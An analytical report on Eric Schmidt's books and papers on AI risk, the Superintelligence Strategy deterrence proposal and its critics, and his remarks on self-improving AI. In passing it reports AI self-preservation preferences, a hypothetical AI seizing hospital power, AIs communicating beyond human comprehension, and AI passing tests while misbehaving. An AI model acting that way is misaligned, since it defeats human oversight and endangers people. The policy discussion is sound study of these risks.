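# Eric Schmidt's writings on AI risk and the AI research Schmidt Sciences funds

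## Schmidt, his philanthropy and the two books written with Henry Kissinger

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and philanthropist. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and executive chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He has co-written two books and a strategy paper on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and he and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, fund academic research on AI safety.

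Schmidt has also advised the US government. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, as FDD (2023), a Washington think tank, notes. He also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which produced a 756-page report. In 2021 he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes as an effort to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. The couple give through several organizations, including Schmidt Futures, which they founded in 2017, and Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy they founded in 2024, which makes the AI safety grants.

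This report uses five terms throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, is a possible route from AGI to superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Deterrence, a much older idea from military strategy, means keeping a rival state from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.

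### *The Age of AI* (2021)

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, became interested in AI by accident. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that he was trying to avoid a lecture on the subject when Schmidt, whom he hardly knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. According to Daniel S. Smith's review of *Genesis*, this happened at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private gathering of politicians and executives. The two men then began meeting regularly with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, now a dean at MIT. The three published an essay, *The Metamorphosis*, in The Atlantic in 2019 and a book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, in 2021.

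Their central claim is that AI now reaches good results in ways people cannot follow. The chess program AlphaZero was given only the rules, with no human strategy, and trained by playing against itself. In less than 24 hours it was better than every grandmaster and every earlier program. Some of its moves looked to experts like obvious mistakes. *Machines Don't Blink*, an extract from the book in Newsweek (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021), credits such programs with "not-quite-human concepts of the games". Chess experts now study AlphaZero's play to learn its strategies.

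The other main example is halicin, an antibiotic from MIT. Schmidt said at the Council on Foreign Relations that biologists and computer scientists wanted a drug unlike those already weakened by resistance, and had about 100 million compounds to search. One neural network generated candidates, and a second graded them by how far they differed from existing antibiotics. The resulting drug appears to work very well, though Kissinger added that "they didn't know why."

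The authors see this as a break with the Enlightenment, when reason and experiment replaced revelation as the way to knowledge and a discovery normally came with an explanation. Schmidt himself compared AI to a teenager, who does things and cannot tell you why.

In both examples, people can check the answer without understanding it. They can see that a chess program keeps winning, and that a drug kills bacteria and is worth a trial. The claim is more worrying where nobody can check the answer before acting, or where the answer is correct but still unacceptable. Schmidt gave an example of a correct but unacceptable answer, in which a computer correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting an aircraft carrier sink with perhaps five thousand people aboard. He said a human would almost certainly refuse, and the computer would go ahead. Kissinger added a subtler worry, close to what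 researchers mean by the alignment problem. If you give a machine your own objective, but its idea of the best means differs very slightly from yours, the gap may be very big after five years.

Schmidt said in December 2021 that in about fifteen years computers would begin to choose their own problems to work on. He concluded that the United States should reach that point first, so that no other country could use such a system against it.

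### Why the authors think AI undermines deterrence

Kissinger and his co-authors argue that nuclear deterrence worked because each side believed that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. To keep believing this, each side had to know roughly what weapons the other had and be able to guess what it would do. Each could estimate the other's warheads and launchers because nuclear technology, as Kissinger recalled, "was large and could be counted", and arms control agreements included monitoring systems to count it. Each could predict the other's behavior because its adversary was human and wanted to survive.

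AI weapons are software, so they can't be counted the way missiles in silos can. A cyberweapon can run on civilian networks and strike from an address that nobody can trace. *The Metamorphosis* also argues that a rival's ignorance of a state's AI capability is itself an advantage, which the state would give up by disclosing the capability in negotiations. Arms control depends on disclosure, so states lose the incentive that made it possible. Kissinger made a related point in 2021, that warning an adversary about a danger he has not thought of may teach him a new weapon.

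They fail on predictability too. In passages that Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes from the book, the authors observe that traditional strategy assumes a human opponent whose calculations fit a recognisable framework. An AI flying an aircraft follows its own logic, so signals and feints that would work on a human pilot may not affect it. Its owner also "may not know exactly how powerful it is".

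An active cyberwar may also leave people no time to decide anything, so each side feels pressure to hand decisions to machines, and a false alarm can then start a war. Schmidt called this the most important danger in the defence field and compared it to launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles on the first signal of an incoming attack. A state that cannot measure or predict the threat and has seconds to respond may be tempted to strike first. The 2019 essay raises the temptation to strike first only as a question, which seems the right level of confidence.

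The argument about speed looks stronger than the argument about counting. Nuclear warheads are as countable as ever, and the threat of retaliation still works unless AI can find the missiles or blind the people who command them. The authors describe a new class of weapon that the old method of deterrence does not cover, and a risk that these weapons will corrupt the warning systems deterrence depends on. This is serious, but it is a narrower claim than the end of deterrence.

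Gardels quotes their proposals at length in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. They say leaders of rival states should talk regularly and compare doctrines, so that each knows the other's red lines. Nuclear states should check whether their fail-safe systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. The major powers should find ways of "maximizing decision time" in a crisis, and humans must bear the final responsibility for using advanced weapons, even where defences are automatic. At home, Kissinger wanted a national group of leading figures to study the problem and companies to publish a study of the implications alongside their AI results.

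Schmidt and his co-authors call for a nonproliferation effort "backed by diplomacy and the threat of force" against states that seek unacceptably destructive AI. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposals, because enforcement would require knowing what AI each state has, and they argue that nobody can know this.

Schmidt said that strategists worked out nuclear doctrine after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that he would like the conversation about AI to happen before a tragedy.

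### *Genesis* (2024)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months the three authors responded in The Wall Street Journal with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023). When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it produced one real title with the wrong date, along with convincing fabrications. They mainly argued that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", and that fluent answers without reasons encourage people to obey.

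That essay connects the first book to the second, *Genesis*. Kissinger worked on *Genesis* until his death in November 2023, and Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, completed it. *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) begins with chapters on discovery, the brain and reality, then covers politics, security, prosperity and science, and ends with a long chapter on strategy.

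Schmidt and his co-authors write that AI could bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a possible future they call a dark enlightenment. In their account, machines give correct answers by methods that are not human, and people come to rely on the answers because they are correct. Asking for reasons, a habit the scientific method took five centuries to establish, then becomes pointless, and people end up trusting the machine much as their ancestors trusted an oracle or a priest. This last step is the weakest part of the argument, since people already trust plenty of things they cannot explain, such as aspirin and aeroplanes, without giving up on science. But some expert can usually explain those things, or at least investigate them, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors are imagining a world in which no expert can.

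Schmidt and Kissinger write that people can either change themselves to keep up with machines or change the machines to fit people.

The first option leads to what they call *Homo technicus*, a human who lives in symbiosis with machines. According to Smith, they describe efforts to fuse humans with machines as merging with the divine. Speaking for himself in 2021, Schmidt had been less enthusiastic. He questioned whether AI could plug directly into a brain, because AI systems were likely to become smart in ways that diverged from human thought, and he expected general intelligence to arrive before any healthy person got an implant.

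The second option is alignment, a word Schmidt and his co-authors use broadly. A machine would have to absorb something like the whole range of human experience, so they ask how anyone could compress that into a form AI can take in. The Wall Street Journal essay had already listed what trust would require: a machine that is accurate and safe, aims that match human goals, and accountability for the people in charge. *Genesis* adds a political element. The Kirkus review of *Genesis* (2024) highlights the phrase "diplomatic alignment of humans", on which Kissinger had coached his co-authors. The idea seems to be that aligning a machine with human values requires some agreement among humans about what those values are. The New York Journal of Books review notes that the book also raises the option of forgoing AGI altogether if the alternative is to risk a single misaligned system.

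The security argument has also changed. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), a Foreign Affairs essay published the same month as the book, argues that the danger begins before anyone deploys a weapon. Whoever first gets superintelligence will want to make sure nobody else does, and will assume rivals are thinking the same. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safe makes the other less safe.

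A leader could act on the wish through sabotage, without going to war. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compares the method to Stuxnet, the computer worm thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI agent could spoil a rival's research while hiding its own presence, or flood the rival's media with disinformation that turns the public against AI. (The 2025 strategy paper later bases a plan on sabotaging rival projects.) Nobody knows who is ahead, and laboratories may stop publishing or publish deliberately misleading results. The authors recall the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who inferred in 1942 that the United States was building a bomb because American and British papers on fission had suddenly stopped. Measuring progress towards "intelligence" would be harder still, and one breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. The authors write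 that such uncertainty would lead a state at the frontier to put "speed and secrecy over safety".

The historian Niall Ferguson, in the foreword to *Genesis*, lists six outcomes that the authors sketch, none of them inviting:

1. Humanity loses control of a race among many actors, each caught in the security dilemma.
2. One winner dominates, free of the checks that used to guarantee others a minimum of safety.
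3. Several superior intelligences emerge instead of one.
4. The companies that own AI gain something close to total social, economic, military and political power.
5. AI finds its most lasting expression in religious structures, more than in national ones.
6. Open-source models spread without control, and small groups or tribes acquire inferior but still considerable AI.

These do not exclude one another, and the authors offer them as possibilities, without odds.

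The book is also much more hopeful than this list suggests. The authors expect AI to create a new standard of wealth, lift much of the burden of labour and class, and equalise living standards across race, sex and nationality. They look forward to cheap synthetic substitutes for resources such as oil and gas, and to longer lives through gene editing. They think AI could quickly test and discard millions of possible lines of scientific inquiry. They propose dividing the wealth that AI models generate into units and sharing it out. They also hope that an impartial machine might mediate between states.

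Schmidt is both optimistic and worried about AI, so Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, oversimplifies when he attributes the book's optimism to the technologists and its warnings to Kissinger. At Harvard on 18 November 2024, the day before publication, Schmidt praised what AI could do for health care, education and the climate, but he also warned of centralised power, misuse and cyber vulnerability. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* found that his recommendations on regulation drew heavily on Cold War experience.

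### What changed between the books

General intelligence was a side issue in 2021. Schmidt explained that because nobody knew when it might arrive, "we simply say this is a possibility". By 2024 superintelligence was central to the security argument, so the main danger shifted from what AI weapons might do in a crisis to what states might do to each other while racing to build the most powerful AI.

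*Genesis* also expresses less confidence in human control of AI than the first book, *The Age of AI*. In an Air University review of the first book, Major Donald Williams Jr. wrote that Schmidt and his co-authors believed AI would stay under human control like other technologies. Ferguson quotes *Genesis* on a threat to human survival. Schmidt said in 2021 that he and his co-authors took no position on machine consciousness, but *Genesis* describes AI systems in time "developing a rudimentary self-consciousness".

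The core of both books is the same, however: machines that are right for reasons nobody can give.

### What reviewers objected to

Russell Glenn (2023), reviewing the first book for the US Army War College, told readers well versed in AI that they would "find little new here", and Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024) called the second book "warmed-over". Schmidt and his co-authors can fairly reply that they did not write the first book for specialists. In 2019 they described the project as a springboard for wider discussion, and Schmidt wanted economists, philosophers and anthropologists to join in. Glenn also thought the book was an effective primer and that its national security implications deserved attention. The reply is weaker for *Genesis*, which came out two years after ChatGPT had started that wider discussion.

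A more serious complaint is that the authors make claims they don't support. Publishers Weekly found "precious little in the way of evidence", objected that the prediction of machine sentience rests on faith in technological progress, and thought the authors paid too little attention to AI's known limitations. Williams doubted that comparisons with ancient religion could show AI to be unlike every earlier technology. The authors can point to real results in chess, the discovery of halicin and the prediction of protein structures. They also concede, as New York Journal of Books notes, that today's systems are "deeply flawed". But those results support the claim about opacity, not the predictions of machine sentience and the end of class conflict, which deserve much less weight.

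In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticized the opacity claim. The first book treats inscrutable AI as inevitable, he argued, when governments could insist on systems that people can examine. He also criticized its proposal to license AI systems after testing their proficiency. Volkswagen built cars that passed emissions tests but broke the rules on the road, he noted, and a clever AI could do the same. This is a good objection, because if nobody can follow a system's reasoning, its behaviour in tests is the only evidence for granting a licence. The 2019 essay's suggestion of "auditing" AI and correcting it when it departs from human values has the same problem.

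The strongest criticism of the books is that they are vague. Publishers Weekly dismissed the advice to develop AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions" as "a vague cop-out". Coleman, however, admired the treatment of corporate power and the call for international cooperation in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*. Some of the proposals in *The Age of AI* are also concrete enough for a government to start on, especially the fail-safe reviews. The books are less concrete on the central problem of how to deter a rival whose capabilities you cannot see, for which they recommend talks and restraint.

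Schmidt more or less conceded this in public between the two books, at an NTI forum with Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive. NTI's announcement dates the event to 24 January, and its *FutureSafe Innovation Forum* page lists it under 2024, about two months after Kissinger's death. Patricia Jaworek of NTI reports that Schmidt was fairly relaxed about existing nuclear systems because they still ran on floppy disks, which are hard to hack, though modernisation would change that. He wanted a human in the loop for both nuclear weapons and drones. He suggested starting with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which states would not test dangerous systems in secret, because a rival might detect the test and react. But he called mutually assured destruction "untested" in the age of AI, and said with some alarm that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward."

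## The 2025 strategy paper and its plan to deter a race to superintelligence

A little over a year after Schmidt told the NTI forum that nobody had a theory of deterrence for AI, he co-wrote a paper proposing one with Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), they treat advanced AI much as strategists treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can also kill on an enormous scale. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to reach superintelligence alone, and they hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from trying.

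### The threats: rival states, terrorists and loss of control

If AI agents can do skilled work, a country's economic strength starts to depend on how many AI chips it has. AI could also produce what Hendrycks and colleagues call superweapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once would let its owner subdue other states without breaking nuclear deterrence. A way to find every missile submarine, or an effective missile shield, would break nuclear deterrence and give one state a "strategic monopoly", leaving every rival at its mercy. Superintelligence matters so much in this account because it would speed up the invention of all these weapons.

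AI helps terrorists by lowering the skill an attack requires. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a similar group with an expert AI assistant could cause far more harm. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI would help attackers more than defenders. A pathogen spreads while scientists are still looking for a cure, and power grids and water systems run old software that may go unpatched for years.

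People could lose control of AI in several ways. Somebody might release a capable agent without safeguards. People could also lose control more slowly, by coming to depend on AI. A company that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind one that does, so AI moves from writing emails to running departments and then supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Workers lose the skills they would need to take over again, and an army that removed its AI would be outmatched. People could still turn the AI off, but doing so would become more disruptive every year. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption.

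This is the least exotic danger in the paper, since it requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile machine. The proposed remedies are limited, however. AI systems would owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve, and forecasting tools would help those people see where their decisions lead. Both might improve the decisions, but neither would make shutting the systems off less disruptive.

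### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a route they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of fully autonomous AI systems carries out recursive self-improvement. The term does not cover research that people do with AI's help.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, around the clock. The paper doesn't claim that this would speed up progress a millionfold, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Assuming a much smaller speed-up seems sensible, since a million researchers would still have to share chips and wait for experiments to finish. But the tenfold figure is itself an assumption, chosen to show how little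 acceleration it would take for AI development to outpace human oversight.

Even with the best existing safeguards, they write, losing control of a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default". They give several reasons:

- Controlling a recursion means controlling its first step, and safeguards on current systems are only moderately reliable.
- Nobody can rehearse the later stages at scale without risking the disaster the rehearsal is meant to prevent.
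- The population of AI researchers keeps changing, so its safeguards must change just as fast, and human inspection slows everything down.
- There may be no second attempt.

These are good reasons to think that nobody could be confident of staying in control. Whether loss of control is *likely* also depends on what the systems would be trying to do. On this point the paper relies on research finding that models acquire consistent preferences in training that nobody programmed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked the existence of an OpenAI system above the life of a middle-class American. That is alarming, but it doesn't measure the probability of losing control, and "highly likely" is best read as the judgement of three informed people.

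Before the first atomic test, physicists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of ten per cent or more. The comparison does not depend on the exact numbers.

### What the paper rejects and what it proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that three well-known strategies fail against these threats.

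The hands-off strategy puts no limits on developers, chip sales or the release of model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI system. Its supporters assume that AI favours defenders, but "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects that assumption.

Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop developing AI once tests revealed a dangerous capability such as hacking. But armies want that capability, and without a way to verify compliance, each power would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

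The monopoly strategy aims for one project to reach superintelligence first. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a version modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. They do not expect China to wait for it to succeed. Schmidt's position had shifted somewhat since 2021, when he wanted the United States to be first to build AI that chooses its own problems. He was now warning that an open bid to be first invites attack.

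The paper's own plan also has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. They would license sales, require notice of every resale, carry out inspections, and require firmware that reports a chip's approximate location. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model with expert virology skills. Publicly available models would have filters, identity checks for sensitive work and mandatory government tests. *The Age of AI* had proposed licensing AI systems. The strategy paper instead proposes making developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

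Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and rogue insiders, but not to try to shut out the best foreign spies. That effort would take years, drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and make sabotage by a nervous rival more likely.

Competitiveness covers many national projects. The most urgent is making high-end AI chips at home, since the world depends on Taiwan for them and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at ten per cent or more. The paper also recommends a secure supply of drones and easier immigration for AI scientists. One of its more original ideas is to give every citizen a key to a share of computing power, which they could use or rent out, so that people whose labour has lost its value would still have something they could withhold.

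This part fits awkwardly with deterrence, because a state that builds chip plants and fills data centres to stay competitive looks to other states much like one preparing to race.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). The argument runs as follows:

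1. A state sets out to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, every other state survives only at its pleasure.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to fail or to succeed, and they have the means.
4. The state can foresee this and cannot protect the project, so it does not start.

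*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article presenting the idea, adds that Vladimir Putin might make the same threat because he has little chance of getting the technology first.

The fourth step depends on large projects being impossible to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies, insiders and hackers could still compromise it. A rival could also strike during construction, or threaten something else that the state building it values.

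*Superintelligence Strategy* describes responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. It says physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this standoff already exists but must be maintained. It recommends that states tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should also put big data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI inspectors might one day read a rival's code and report only whether it complied, whereas human inspectors would learn secrets in the process. Eventually states might share off switches. The standoff is meant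 to be temporary. Once it had allowed enough time for trust to develop, countries could jointly run and supervise a slow process of AI improving AI, and divide the benefits.

The strategy paper relies on sabotage to keep the peace, although only months earlier Schmidt's essay with Kissinger and Mundie had listed sabotage among the dangers of an AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. Their denial is only partly convincing, because they also advise states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks against AI projects.

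### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, wrote an early critique. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is built around a first strike.

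In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy list seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) work, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find each one missing or doubtful in the case of AI.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Schmidt did not co-write the reply, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the critics. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works by pre-emption and so needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They write that the nuclear parallel was meant to explain the idea.

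This answers the seven-point list, but if MAIM does not work like MAD, then decades without nuclear war are no evidence that MAIM would be stable. A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows how the incentives differ. In a nuclear standoff, the more damage retaliation would do, the more a side must stand to gain before a first strike makes sense, so waiting is safe. In a race to AGI, the loser can't strike back and is ruined along with the winner if the winner's system is misaligned, so waiting is no longer safe and each side has reason to move early.

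### Poor visibility

A state can sabotage the right project at the right time only if it knows how far its rival has got. *The Age of AI* argued that nobody can count AI weapons, and Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case against MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch, but new algorithms, which can matter as much, are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from two American administrations with a model that cost far less to build than its American rivals.

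The United States could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines it seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attacking. American spies might instead miss a new design altogether. More intensive spying is also risky, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the work too.

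Inspections would help, but David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that the plan for getting them is circular. He points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to let states demand inspections, but the threat is not credible until a state can see what it is threatening.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states in any race to superintelligence will spy, misjudge and panic, with or without MAIM, and that its inspections and agreed escalation ladder would at least reduce the damage. They are right that the uncertainty comes from the race. But under MAIM, states must also be ready to attack despite that uncertainty, which led the RAND authors to predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The reply works if inspections are already running. In the minimal version of MAIM, which needs no treaty, states must rely on espionage alone, and most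 of the objection stands.

### Unclear red lines

Unlike a missile launch, AI progress comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that the paper's clearest red line, fully automated AI research, is about as late as a red line could be. If recursive self-improvement took days or weeks, a rival might not notice until it was over. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers keep finding new abilities in a model after they have trained it.

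Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, AI that recursively improves itself would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. They add that a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

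The power grid example is weaker than it looks because only the American response is vague. The offence would be obvious, since everyone would notice a power cut. With AI research the offence is vague too, so a government might cross the line without knowing it or persuade itself that it had not. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that inspections could support earlier lines with a wider margin.

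### Whether sabotage costs enough to deter

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version. By his figure, Stuxnet hit about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, well below the fifth that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie cite. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects and both carry on more slowly.

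The RAND researchers add that a state faces essentially the same outcome, "loss of the program", whether it gives up its AI project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead with it.

A small calculation makes the point. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let V be the value of winning, C the cost of the project, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and P any extra penalty that comes with being stopped. If holding back is worth zero, racing pays when

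(1 − s)V − C − sP > 0.

| Case | V | C | s | P | Result | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage alone | 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | races |
| Sabotage plus a penalty | 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 10 | −4 | holds back |
| The same penalty, a larger prize | 1,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 86 | races |
| The same penalty, weaker sabotage | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | races |

In the first row, the state races even though sabotage works nine times out of ten. A penalty deters it, but for Abecassis that penalty would probably mean attacks on things other than AI projects, which is a much more dangerous kind of threat. The third row is a problem for the paper because *Superintelligence Strategy* insists that the prize is close to total power. A state that expects a rival to win if it stops would also score holding back below zero. If it scored holding back at −10, racing would be the better option even at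 −4.

A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to carry out its threat. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. They argue that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and that the fortifications would reveal what it was doing. In the calculation, this spending raises C. With no penalty, raising C from 5 to 15 changes the result in the first row from 5 to −5. But if the extra protection also cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 0.9 to 0.8, the result returns to 5 and the state races. Hendrycks and Khoja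 do not believe that a state would press on against a robust response, but this is a forecast of how leaders behave under pressure, and critics predict the opposite. The claim that MAIM would slow a racing state is easier to defend, though much weaker than the claim that it would deter one.

### The debate since the reply

In December 2025, Delaney returned to the question with rough odds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but a one-in-four chance is worth taking seriously, even if it is too low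 to call this outcome "the default".

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, continue to monitor each other and invest, and harden and disperse their systems. MAIM, by contrast, would keep data centres vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

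Much of this disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If he is right, MAIM risks a war to prevent something that would not have happened. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, promises and hardened servers may not reassure the country that is behind. The race is dangerous even if nobody carries out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

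*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) defends the moratorium that the strategy paper dismissed. It uses game theory to argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest if its leaders think losing control would be bad enough, and it finds signs that leaders are starting to see that outcome as worse. The argument should appeal to Hendrycks and colleagues, who think a full-speed recursion would probably escape control. Leaders who shared that view would have a reason to stop even without sabotage by rivals, but they would still need a way to check that their rivals had stopped too.

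## Schmidt's public remarks on self-improving AI and catastrophic risk

In talks and interviews, Schmidt says people should unplug runaway AI, a simpler answer than the strategy paper gives. He used to think this would never be necessary.

### From dismissal to "unplug them all"

At Columbia University in March 2016, Schmidt, then chairman of Alphabet, said that fears of computers running amok belonged in the movies. He argued that AI could solve a problem only after people had done the hard work of defining it (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). Google's Go program had just beaten the world's top player, but teams had spent two years building it. That June, Schmidt and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun published an essay in Fortune called *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*.

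The next February, he told the RSA security conference in San Francisco that he had been "proven completely wrong" about whether AI would work. Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, explains that Schmidt had doubted machine learning would scale up or generalise beyond narrow tasks, until a Google neural network learned to recognise cats on YouTube in 2012. He had not changed his mind about the danger. He still thought general AI was decades away, and he called apocalyptic scenarios "important philosophical questions, but ones that we're not facing right now."

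By 2024, Schmidt had said in a Harvard talk that Nikola excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum that people are okay as long as the AI system "isn't busy learning on its own". He expected that some years after AGI, computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence would rise very fast. His remedy was, "We're going to unplug them all." As an example of the danger, he described someone telling a computer to immediately start learning everything. The computer learns about French, science and politics, then learns that it needs electricity and hacks into a hospital to take some.

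Schmidt gave two conditions for unplugging AI systems: that they learn without supervision, and that they communicate in a language nobody can read. He repeated the first to George Stephanopoulos of ABC News in December 2024, saying, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). Here he proposed only considering it, which is much weaker than unplugging all such systems.

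In September 2026, the Bosnian site Dnevnik.ba (2026) reported the second condition, Schmidt's advice to unplug agents that develop their own language, as if it were new. The remark is probably old, so the story is poor evidence of what he thought in 2026. The predictions reported with it, about longer context windows, AI agents and software written from plain instructions, match those in an earlier Stanford interview. According to Scraps from the Loft, Stanford took that interview down at Schmidt's request after he admitted misspeaking.

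### Whether self-improvement has begun

Schmidt said that "the computers are now doing self-improvement" at an April 2025 event held by his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He added that "they don't have to listen to us anymore", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. Taken literally, these remarks meant that the condition he had given ABC four months earlier had been met. But City AM also quotes him as saying that "the scientists are in charge and AI is helping them", which he called the right order.

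In a longer quotation on the web page *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, Schmidt said research groups at OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that computers were generating 10 to 20 per cent of the code in their research programmes. "That's called recursive self improvement," he said. By that standard, the term covers a programmer working with a good AI assistant. The strategy paper he had co-written only weeks before used a stricter definition, which required full autonomy.

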